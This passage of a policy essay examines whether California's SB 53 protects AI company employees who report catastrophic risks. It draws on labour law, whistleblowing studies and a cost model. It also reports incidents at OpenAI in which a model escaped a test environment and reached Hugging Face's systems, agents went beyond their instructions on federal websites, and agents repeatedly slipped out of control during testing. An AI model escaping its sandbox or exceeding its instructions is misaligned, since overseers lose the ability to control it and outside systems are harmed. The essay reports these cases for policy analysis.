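Employees who refuse together may have a claim under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects collective action over working conditions even without a union. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, and concern for the public may not count as concern about working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board denied protection to nursing home employees who had complained to the state about excessive heat, because they had acted on behalf of the residents, not themselves. A group of engineers would have a stronger claim if they also objected to something that affects their own jobs, such as orders to skip safety checks when they could later be blamed for skipping them.

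Some laws, including New York's section 740, protect employees who refuse work because of danger to others. In Britain, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), where a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that those persons include the public. California has no equivalent for AI staff. An engineer dismissed for refusing could sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy and cite SB 53 as the source of the policy, but this argument is untested, so she would risk her job by relying on it.

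A refusal can stop work that turns out to be safe, which is a reason to require more of someone who refuses than of someone who reports. This reason is weaker at a company with hundreds of engineers, where a manager can usually give the task to somebody else.

### OpenAI's employees in 2026

The closest thing to a real test came at OpenAI in 2026. Months before one of the company's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the workers said that OpenAI added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces this account from the New York Times.

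An executive is a permitted recipient under SB 53, so the emails could have been protected disclosures if they met the law's other conditions. If the two were covered employees, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the unmonitored tests created a catastrophic risk, such as a large cyberattack with no human oversight. Reporting a violation might have been easier. OpenAI's governance framework lists among its security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outside connections. An employee who knew that some tests lacked these protections could have reported a breach. But OpenAI published the framework only on May 28, possibly after the emails, and tests would still count as sandboxed if the sandbox failed because of an unknown flaw.

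The Times described managers who ignored a warning, and a ban on retaliation doesn't make managers act on warnings. SB 53's anonymous channel addresses that problem better, because OpenAI would have had to share the employees' reports with its directors.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. OpenAI attributed the pause to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training and test run in which models used tools. The largest planned run stayed on hold.

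A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In a November statement, OpenAI said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and was prompted by a research model that had gained limited internet access.

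Employees may have influenced these decisions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings by former researchers before Altman told staff in September that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause. But the incidents are enough to explain why OpenAI stopped, and there is no sign that a report under SB 53 contributed.

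Around the end of the second pause, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent audit. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she was told it was for opening an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of violations of its information-handling rules, and it did not link the firings to METR or the incident.

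If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 may still not help him. METR is not an agency, a manager or a covered colleague, so what he told it wasn't a protected disclosure, even though he said "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI also wouldn't clearly break its governance framework by cutting METR off, since the framework provides only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The three would have a better claim if they had also raised a catastrophic risk or a violation with someone at OpenAI who had authority over them, and if that had contributed to the firings. In their joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to a news site. SB 53 wouldn't have protected such a leak.

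Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause in place until there is independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the pause had ended on October 1, and SB 53 did not require the company to wait for outside approval before resuming training.

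## Evidence on whether legal protection makes employees report

Some employees expose wrongdoing even when the law gives them little protection. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), employees exposed 17%, more than auditors, the media or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Most of the study period came before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of public companies federal protection for reporting fraud.

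Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because, they say, the protections bring 40% of fraud to light in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That 40% may include tips from customers and suppliers. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier draft of Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's paper, cites a study by fraud examiners in which employees' tips revealed only about a fifth of cases. These figures describe how people discover fraud. To measure the effect of legal protection, researchers have to compare employees who have it with employees who don't.

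### A laboratory test of protection

Mechtenberg and colleagues made that comparison in an experiment with 600 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, four people played an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain 50 points through misconduct, and the third party then lost 70 points if nobody detected it. The employee decided whether to report if the employer misbehaved, and whether to report if the employer didn't. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported, and could pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. The employer could then fire the employee, who would then lose that round's wage.

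In about half the rounds, the employee was less productive than a replacement, so the employer had a reason to fire her anyway. If reporting protected her job, she had a reason to make a false report.

Employees in one group had no protection. In a second, any report protected the employee from dismissal, which is roughly how a reasonable belief standard works if every report is reasonable. In a third, a report protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

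| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who made false reports | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who made false reports | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
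| Misconduct by employers of less productive employees | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Misconduct by employers of more productive employees | 42% | 56% | 46% |

In an experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection for any report made employees much more willing to report real misconduct, but it also led to many more false reports, and prosecutors responded by investigating less. Prosecutors gained 10 points for investigating an employer who had misbehaved and lost 20 for investigating one who had not. If p is the chance that a report is true, investigating gains points on average only when 10p > 20(1 − p), or p > 2/3. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection and 58% with protection for any report. Many prosecutors investigated anyway, especially those who were generous to a stranger in a separate game at the end of the session. But misconduct didn't fall as predicted.

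Protecting only confirmed reports removed most of the false ones and kept most of the true ones. The 2017 draft cited this as a reason to doubt laws that protect people on the basis of belief, but the 2018 version says the stricter rule is not a policy recommendation, because real whistleblowers may wait years for a court to confirm their reports and investigators make mistakes. When investigations missed 30% of misconduct, employers misbehaved more often.

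The stricter rule would work much worse at an AI company. Employees in the experiment knew whether their employer had misbehaved, but a safety researcher often has only ambiguous test results. If the law protected only correct reports, the researcher who put the chance of a dangerous ability at 26% would go unprotected about three times in four. She would probably keep quiet, even though a 26% chance that a model can help someone make a nerve agent is well worth reporting.

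The experiment probably exaggerates the problem of false reports, because employees who reported could not be dismissed. Under SB 53, a developer can still fire a poor performer who has made a report if it can prove it would have fired them anyway. The experiment also can't reproduce the fear of losing a career, because a dismissed employee lost 40 points, worth about €2.70 if the computer picked that round for payment.

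For a law like SB 53, the most important limit of Mechtenberg and colleagues' study is that the harm was the same size every time. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a stakes threshold might screen out false reports or mostly silence people with true reports of smaller dangers. The results suggest that whoever receives the reports may stop taking them seriously if too many are wrong, which would matter a great deal for a state attorney general's office with few AI experts.

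### Complaints about physical danger

The experiment was about misconduct resembling fraud. Evidence on reporting danger comes mainly from ordinary workplaces, where the concerns are hazards such as machinery and chemicals. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so some of the additional complaints evidently had merit. The effect was concentrated at firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

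This is good evidence that fear of losing a job keeps people from reporting danger. But Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied unemployment benefits rather than legal rights, and those benefits would replace very little of an AI engineer's pay. For them, the nearest equivalent would be a guarantee that fired whistleblowers keep their equity, which SB 53 doesn't expressly provide.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied legal rights directly, using the spread of the public policy exception, a judge-made ban on dismissals that violate public policy. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. They compared changes in injury rates across states that adopted it at different times and estimated that it reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%. The effect appeared the year after adoption and lasted for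 several years. They attribute about 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994 to the exception.

Statutes against retaliation had weaker and less consistent effects than the public policy exception, except in states where employers faced large penalties for breaking them. The exception usually cost employers more than a statute did, because fired workers could seek punitive damages. By this standard SB 53 looks weak, since it is unclear whether even a $10,000 penalty applies to retaliation over a danger report. An AI employee in California can also sue under the public policy exception, which the state's courts were the first to adopt, but she would have to persuade a court that it covers a warning about legal conduct.

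Johnson and colleagues measured injuries rather than reports. The exception also protected workers who claimed compensation after an injury, so some of the improvement may have come from those claims rather than from whistleblowing. Employers complied better with safety regulations after states adopted the exception, as one would expect if they feared complaints, but either explanation could account for this.

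There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect at AI companies. A worker who reports an unguarded saw protects herself and her colleagues, while an AI employee who reports a catastrophic risk mostly protects strangers. The exception also reduced injuries much more at unionized employers, perhaps because unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, and most AI researchers have no union. In *Unionized workers are more likely to assert their right*, Sojourner describes a study he and Jooyoung Yang did of more than 70,000 unionization votes held between 1985 and 2009. They concentrated on very close votes, because workplaces that narrowly voted for a union should otherwise resemble those that narrowly voted against one, and found that unionized workers were more likely to speak up about hazards.

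### How often protected employees win

Employees may also hesitate because the protection doesn't work well in practice. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every retaliation case that the US Department of Labor decided in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, more than 700 decisions. The act has the same contributing-factor test as SB 53. OSHA found for the employee in only 13 of the 361 cases it resolved (3.6%). On appeal, the department's administrative law judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5%).

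Most of these employees lost on legal grounds, without a decision on whether the report had led to the punishment. Judges relied on such grounds in 95.2% of their rejections and OSHA in 66.7%. Some employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and others because they had reported fraud in general rather than fraud on shareholders, or hadn't been specific enough. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline. Employees won 55.6% of the cases in which a judge reached the question of causation, but only 10.7% of those in which OSHA did. Moberly attributes OSHA's low rate to the agency misapplying the burden of proof.

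This is the best evidence that a whistleblower law's definitions can leave employees unprotected even when its rules of proof favor them. SB 53's definitions let a developer's lawyers argue that the employee wasn't covered, that the harm would come from several incidents, or that a human was overseeing the cyberattack, before anyone considers why the company fired her. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has fewer such obstacles, but it would also send complaints to the Labor Department with a 90-day deadline.

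The 3.6% figure makes the law look worse than it was because it leaves out 99 cases settled for undisclosed sums, according to Treasury & Risk's *Some Employees Might Feel a Little Grumpy or Dopey* (2007). If every settlement counts as a win, employees won 112 of 460 cases, or about 24%. Michael Delikat, a lawyer who heads an employment practice, told the magazine that companies resolve many more disputes before anyone files a complaint, and that some claimants are simply disgruntled or were fired for other reasons.

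OSHA's record didn't improve with experience. From 2002 to May 2011, it found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). It did little better when workers reported conditions that could kill them. NELP's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* analyzed 1,744 complaints from the first six months of the pandemic. OSHA dismissed or closed 54% without investigating and resolved 2%. NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, argued that this undermines workers' confidence that the law will protect them.

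If the chance of winning is 24% rather than the 60% assumed earlier, the expected loss for someone with Kokotajlo's $1.7 million stake rises from $680,000 to about $1.3 million (0.76 × $1.7 million), even if every win or settlement restores the whole stake. SB 53 claims go to court rather than to OSHA, so an employee's chances may be better than 24%, but 60% is not a safe assumption.

Whistleblowers can also lose income for years. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used data on up to 1,168 people who had reported fraud on the US government and found that their long-term income fell by about 8.6%. An engineer earning $557,000 would lose about $48,000 a year at that rate. This estimate is rough because engineers with scarce skills may find new jobs more easily than most people who report fraud, but they also tend to have more unvested equity to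 lose.

### Duties and rewards

Besides protecting employees from retaliation, legislators could require them to report, fine them for silence or pay them for reporting. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared these approaches with protection in a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees. They found that offering money sometimes leads to less reporting, probably because payment makes a moral act seem mercenary. The subjects answered questions about reporting illegal conduct without risking their own jobs, so the results are better evidence of people's motives than of how many would actually report.

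Other studies disagree about how serious this problem is. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards significantly increased whistleblowing and didn't substantially weaken other motives. Dey and colleagues found that when appeals courts increased the rewards for reporting fraud on the government, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the cases weren't worse. But Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found in a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry that moral concerns can reverse the effect of a reward. His subjects were deciding whether to report colleagues, which may feel more like betrayal than reporting a company does.

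SB 53 offers no rewards for reporting, and it may not need to. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025) surveyed people about hypothetical violations and found that how much they cared about others strongly predicted their willingness to report. People who joined an AI company's safety team because they feared a disaster probably care more about others than most employees do. Removing their fear of ruin may do more to encourage them to report than a payment would, although none of these studies tested that on AI staff.

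### What is known about AI employees

There is less evidence on AI employees. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. This suggests that employees have concerns to report, but it doesn't show how many of them knew their rights or trusted the available channels.

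Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 American workers, and 33% said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting problems at work. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. The question was also hypothetical, and people may be more or less willing to report than they expect.

Former AI employees have described similar fears. In 2024 Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-lead of its Ethical AI team, told a Senate committee that a whistleblower is alone "against a company making a ton of money". A year earlier, she had said she was terrified of never getting another technology job. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, described how its exit agreements threatened departing employees' equity. The San Francisco Public Press reported the testimony and noted that the AI whistleblowers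 who testified or signed the Right to Warn letter have continued their careers. Whistleblowers at Meta, however, faced years of unemployment and financial hardship. People who testify before the Senate are also unusual, since the employees most afraid of reporting are the least likely to appear in such accounts.

Ganz and Koch think the main obstacle to reporting, ahead of fear of retaliation, is the expectation that nobody will act on a report, although they offer no survey of AI staff to support this. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests would have had good reason to agree. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, add that employees often don't know that regulators have whistleblower programs, or doubt that regulators will investigate. SB 53's notices should help inform covered employees, but they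 can't reduce doubts about investigation unless the attorney general visibly acts on reports.

Company policies could affect whether employees report, and AIWI campaigns for developers to publish theirs. Anthropic has published its rules on reporting noncompliance with its voluntary safety policy. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board, rather than executives or company lawyers, oversee a developer's reporting channel, and that employees be able to report directly to the board. Outsiders can check a published policy for such features, but to learn whether employees trust the channel, someone would have to ask them or count how many use it.

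### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but official figures on its use aren't due until 2027. From January 1 of that year, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. Until the first annual report is published, outsiders will hear about an employee's report mainly if the employee, the company or a journalist makes it public, as happened with the warnings at OpenAI.

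The official figures will also omit much of the reporting the law is supposed to encourage. They won't include employees who tell a manager, use the anonymous channel or go to a federal authority. In most cases, they won't include engineers outside the safety team who report a framework violation under section 1102.5. Retaliation claims can also stay out of public view, because developers can require private arbitration and many disputes end in a confidential settlement.

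If the attorney general's first report lists very few disclosures, readers won't be able to tell why from the total alone. Employees may have had no serious concerns, or managers may have dealt with concerns reported internally, which would be a success. But employees may also have been afraid to report, not known whether they were covered, or thought the danger they saw was too small to qualify.

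Comparing the number of reports before and after a law takes effect may not show whether the law worked. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that if the number stays the same, the law could have failed, or it could have made employees more willing to report while deterring misconduct. For example, if there are 20 problems and employees report 30% of them, there are 6 reports. If the law halves the number of problems and doubles the share reported, there are still 6 reports, but the number of unreported problems falls from 14 to 4.

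Researchers can't easily solve this with the methods they used on workplace safety. Johnson and colleagues had injury records from dozens of states that changed their law at different times, whereas SB 53 covers only a small number of companies, and catastrophes are too rare to count. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. The attorney general could also produce evidence about whistleblowing by publishing what happened after each kind of report, such as how many led to an investigation and how many of those investigations confirmed a danger. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish outcomes and processing times as well as the number of cases. But with only a few developers and perhaps a handful of reports, these details could reveal who made the reports.

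## The argument that tying protection to stakes strengthens resistance

If a developer reaches a pause threshold and carries on, an employee who disagrees can object, report it or keep quiet. For SB 53's danger route to make her likelier to resist, five things have to be true:

1. Fear of retaliation keeps employees silent.
2. Legal protection reduces that fear.
3. A danger at a pause threshold is grave enough to meet the legal bar.
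4. Employees can tell that it is.
5. Their reports reach someone able to change the decision.

The argument fails if any of these five conditions is false. If each held for 80% of employees, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Three of the conditions, those about fear, protection and a capable recipient, matter for any whistleblower law. The height of the threshold mainly affects the other two, whether the danger qualifies and whether employees can tell that it does, so the case for a high threshold depends on them.

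### Fear, and what protection does about it

OpenAI's firing of three safety employees is good recent evidence that employees fear speaking up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". They have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI disputes their account, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). But colleagues who can't tell which account is right still have reason to be careful.

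AI employees do speak out, though. In July 2026 senior staff at the biggest AI companies publicly urged the US government to slow AI development, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on the pace of development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Signing a petition is much safer than reporting a broken safeguard in a particular model. A petition needn't reveal test results, and a company can't easily fire 394 people, whereas only a handful may know about the safeguard.

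Studies of students and ordinary workplaces suggest that protection encourages people to report, but the studies mostly concern dismissal. AI employees may fear retaliation that is harder to prove. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. SB 53 also covers retaliation short of dismissal, but a researcher whose managers stop inviting her to meetings will struggle to show that they did it because she reported.

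Remedies can also be slow. Wilson and colleagues describe a federal investigation into retaliation against the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett that took nearly four years, and another three years passed before he gave sworn testimony. SB 53 at least lets a covered employee ask a judge for a temporary order straight away.

Another quoted employee knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. SB 53's notices and its limits on such agreements should correct that kind of mistake for covered employees. Protection probably reduces fear, but less for people who expect managers to sideline them quietly.

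### Whether the danger is grave enough

SB 53 itself provides the best reason to think that a danger at a pause threshold will qualify. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the employee can cite the company's own framework as evidence. The company would then have to argue that no reasonable person could have feared the kind of catastrophe the threshold was meant to detect.

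This argument works well for a threshold such as a model's ability to help a novice make a nerve agent. The company can reply that its safeguards make the remaining risk immaterial, but that reply is weak if the safeguards have failed in testing.

It works less well for other thresholds. A model that can automate AI research may be a good reason to pause, but automating research is not on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. The employee would have to argue that it will lead to a model that evades control or to another listed harm. Some pause thresholds concern missing knowledge, such as a rule that training can't continue until the company has documented why it is safe. If nobody has written the document, the employee knows that the company doesn't understand the risk, but not that the risk is catastrophic.

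A cautious company sets its pause threshold well below the point of disaster so that it has time to build safeguards. The lower the threshold, the weaker the evidence of catastrophe will be when a model reaches it. An employee who has no violation to report may therefore have the least protection at the most cautious companies.

OpenAI's losses of control show how large this gap could be. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Any of them might have justified stopping a test, but the complaint's introduction describes intrusions into databases,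 websites and OpenAI's own systems, not injuries. To report one as a danger, an employee would have had to connect it with a catastrophe.

The complaint might now help her do that. The California Attorney General argues that a future loss of control could put almost any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet at risk. OpenAI disputes these allegations, but a judge may hesitate to call an employee unreasonable for sharing the state's view. Even so, the legal standard fits some pause thresholds much better than others.

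### Whether employees can tell

The employee needs only a reasonable belief, and a safety researcher is better placed than almost anyone to form one. But she also has to predict whether a judge, perhaps years later, will find it reasonable.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration, and apart from L, which is close to Kokotajlo's stake, the numbers are invented. Suppose retaliation is certain and costs the employee L. Let q be the chance that a court finds her report protected, and c the share of the loss that the remedies then repay. With probability q she loses (1 − c)L, and otherwise she loses all of L, so her expected loss is

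L(1 − qc).

If L is $2 million and c is 0.5, she expects to lose $1.1 million when q is 0.9 and $1.7 million when q is 0.3.

A high threshold can easily produce the lower figure, even if no single condition is very hard to meet. Suppose an employee with early, ambiguous test results has these chances of persuading a court, each assuming that she has won on the points before it:

- 80% that she is a covered employee
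- 70% that the danger involves conduct on SB 53's list and would arise from a single incident
- 60% that there is a material risk of enough casualties or damage
- 90% that the danger is specific and substantial

Her overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30. Under a law that protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger, only the last condition applies, and q is 0.9.

Under SB 53, the catastrophic-risk threshold is an extra condition, so it can't raise q on the same evidence unless it leads judges to read "specific and substantial" more generously. The 90% figure is optimistic for an improbable disaster, because a report about one might fail the ordinary standard too.

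If the employee waits a month for more tests and her chances on the second and third conditions rise to 90%, q becomes about 0.58 and her expected loss falls by about $280,000, to $1.42 million. Under the lower standard she had little to gain by waiting, because her chance was already 90%. A high threshold gives employees a reason to delay, and the company may have released the model by the time the evidence is good enough.

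Separate protection for reporting violations of the law can offset much of this. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee who knew that the company had not published required assessments could have reported this without predicting any casualties.

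Suppose the employee has a 70% chance of showing reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, in addition to her 30% chance of showing it for the danger. If the two are independent, her chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. If she could win on the danger only in cases where she would also win on the violation, that chance is 0.7.

| Situation | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
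| High threshold, early evidence | 0.30 | $1.70 million |
| High threshold, stronger evidence | 0.58 | $1.42 million |
| High threshold, early evidence, plus a possible violation | 0.70 to 0.79 | $1.21 million to $1.30 million |
| Low threshold, early evidence | 0.90 | $1.10 million |

Even a certain win would leave her $1 million worse off, because the remedies repay only half of her loss. If they repaid 90%, her expected loss at a q of 0.9 would be $380,000. If a legislature lowered the threshold but left lost equity out of the remedies, she would still expect to bear more than half of her loss.

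As well as making reporting more expensive for the employee, a high threshold makes retaliation cheaper for the developer. If the developer has to pay whatever the employee recovers, firing her costs it an expected $900,000 when q is 0.9 and $300,000 when q is 0.3, plus legal fees.

The model leaves out much, including conscience, friendships at work and career damage. It also uses the true chance of protection, whereas people act on the chance they think they have. An employee with a 70% chance of winning may stay silent because she has read about the 50-victim threshold and assumes she has no case. Free advice could narrow that gap, and Ganz and Koch mention that charities offer whistleblowers legal and technical help. But they object, fairly, that people shouldn't have to rely on charity to report a catastrophe.

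### What a high threshold may do well

A high threshold may lead employees and managers to see warnings about AI catastrophe as legitimate. A researcher who fears that a model will help start a pandemic can sound alarmist in a meeting about release dates. She can raise the subject more easily when state law names that danger and the company has to remind her of her right to report it. This effect is plausible, though none of the studies of whistleblowing tests it on AI staff. A general law on "substantial and specific" dangers might have a weaker effect because it doesn't mention AI.

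However, the signal can mislead employees. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility while the law was still presented as protecting whistleblowers. An employee who has heard only that California protects AI whistleblowers may report a danger that doesn't qualify for protection, and be worse off than if she had known the law was narrow.

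A high threshold should also mean fewer and graver reports, which would help an office with few AI experts. But screening reports by gravity doesn't make them more likely to be right. Suppose employees would make 80 reports of smaller dangers, of which 60 are right, and 20 reports of catastrophic ones, of which 4 are right. A high threshold that stopped all the smaller reports would cut the total from 100 to 20, but the share that are right would fall from 64% to 20%. The four correct warnings might still matter more than all the other reports, and officials might find them sooner among 20 reports than among 100. That is a decent reason to read the gravest reports first, but an office can do so without denying protection to employees who report smaller dangers.

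The political argument is that a narrow law is better than none. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53's supporters needed his signature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Senate passed SB 53 37 to 0 and the committee approved it 10 to 0, before the September amendments. The bill still covered ordinary employees then, which evidently wasn't a problem for legislators, though it may have been for the governor.

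Those votes don't show whether a lower threshold could have passed, because every version of the bill had a high one. New York and Illinois have enacted low thresholds, but their laws cover all industries, so AI companies have less reason to complain of special treatment. The committee lists other concessions that probably mattered more to developers, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The high threshold may have helped win Newsom's signature, but nobody has shown that it was necessary.

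California could accept a high threshold for now and lower it later. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to build in ways to adapt thresholds as technology changes. SB 53 does this for the companies it covers by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

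### What it may do badly

Serious accidents often begin with smaller lapses, and one person may not see enough of them to recognize the danger. Wilson and colleagues make this point about Boeing, where ten more employees came forward after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen hazards, but they didn't know about one another, so none could describe the whole problem.

The same could happen at an AI company. One engineer might know that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend, another that an agent reached an outside server, and a third that managers shortened a safety test. None of them could reasonably claim to have found a catastrophic risk, but an official with all three reports might see a company losing control of its models. A high threshold discourages the separate reports that the official would need to recognize this. It makes more sense as a test for when an authority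 should intervene than for what it may hear.

A high threshold also makes employees argue about how many people could be killed or injured. Suppose a researcher finds that a safeguard fails one time in five. The useful questions are why it fails and whether the company can fix it before release. If the company fires her and she sues, the lawyers will instead ask how many people an attacker could have reached, how many would have been seriously injured, and whether there would have been one attack or several. Both sides will hire experts to speculate about the answers. She also has a reason to describe the most lethal plausible scenario from the start, which may make her colleagues take her less seriously.

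Whistleblowers can avoid these arguments by using the violation route, but only for lapses that break a rule. A developer doesn't have to report an incident merely because it lost control of a model in a test, so many of the 80 losses of control may have been too small to qualify under either route.

### What an authority could do with a report

Suppose the employee reports a danger that breaks no AI rule, and her report qualifies for protection. The attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 only if the developer has broken one of its duties, such as by misleading the public or ignoring its framework. Staff on the whistleblower hotline must refer calls to the appropriate authority, but no authority is responsible for stopping a lawful but dangerous model. The attorney general may also pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. That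 could lead to a new law, but rarely in time to affect a release planned for the following week.

Federal recipients of reports are no better able to act on them. LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive safety claims, but a developer that makes such claims has probably broken the law. An agency could still ask a company to delay a release, and a company that wants federal contracts might agree, but that depends on goodwill and on whether officials understand the report.

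California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests that his office has more power than SB 53 gives it. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

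If the courts accept the nuisance theory, creating a grave enough danger could itself be unlawful, even if the developer fully complies with SB 53, and an insider's report could be valuable evidence. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. An employee's warning to managers could similarly show that an AI developer knew about a danger.

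The theory could also help employees who aren't covered. Maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanor in California, and section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a state statute. A pretraining engineer could argue that her report of a dangerous model disclosed a nuisance, and that argument would not require 50 victims. No court has accepted it for an AI model, so relying on it would be a considerable risk, but the argument would become much stronger if Bonta won.

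The suit also shows how slowly the attorney general moves. Bonta filed it on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and more than six weeks after his office served a subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An employee who had the relevant test results could have saved investigators much of that time. The attorney general can ask a court for an urgent order, but he would need good evidence and someone able to explain it to a judge.

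Xinhua reports that the suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, but an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more.

Expertise is another constraint. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, taken before SB 53 took effect, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't say how many people answered, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually pessimistic. The state has begun to respond. The attorney general's office announced it was hiring an AI expert, and Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works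 at the Office of Emergency Services. Bullock and Arnold had recommended a dedicated office or hotline for AI reports, because without one there might be no clear chain of command for handling them.

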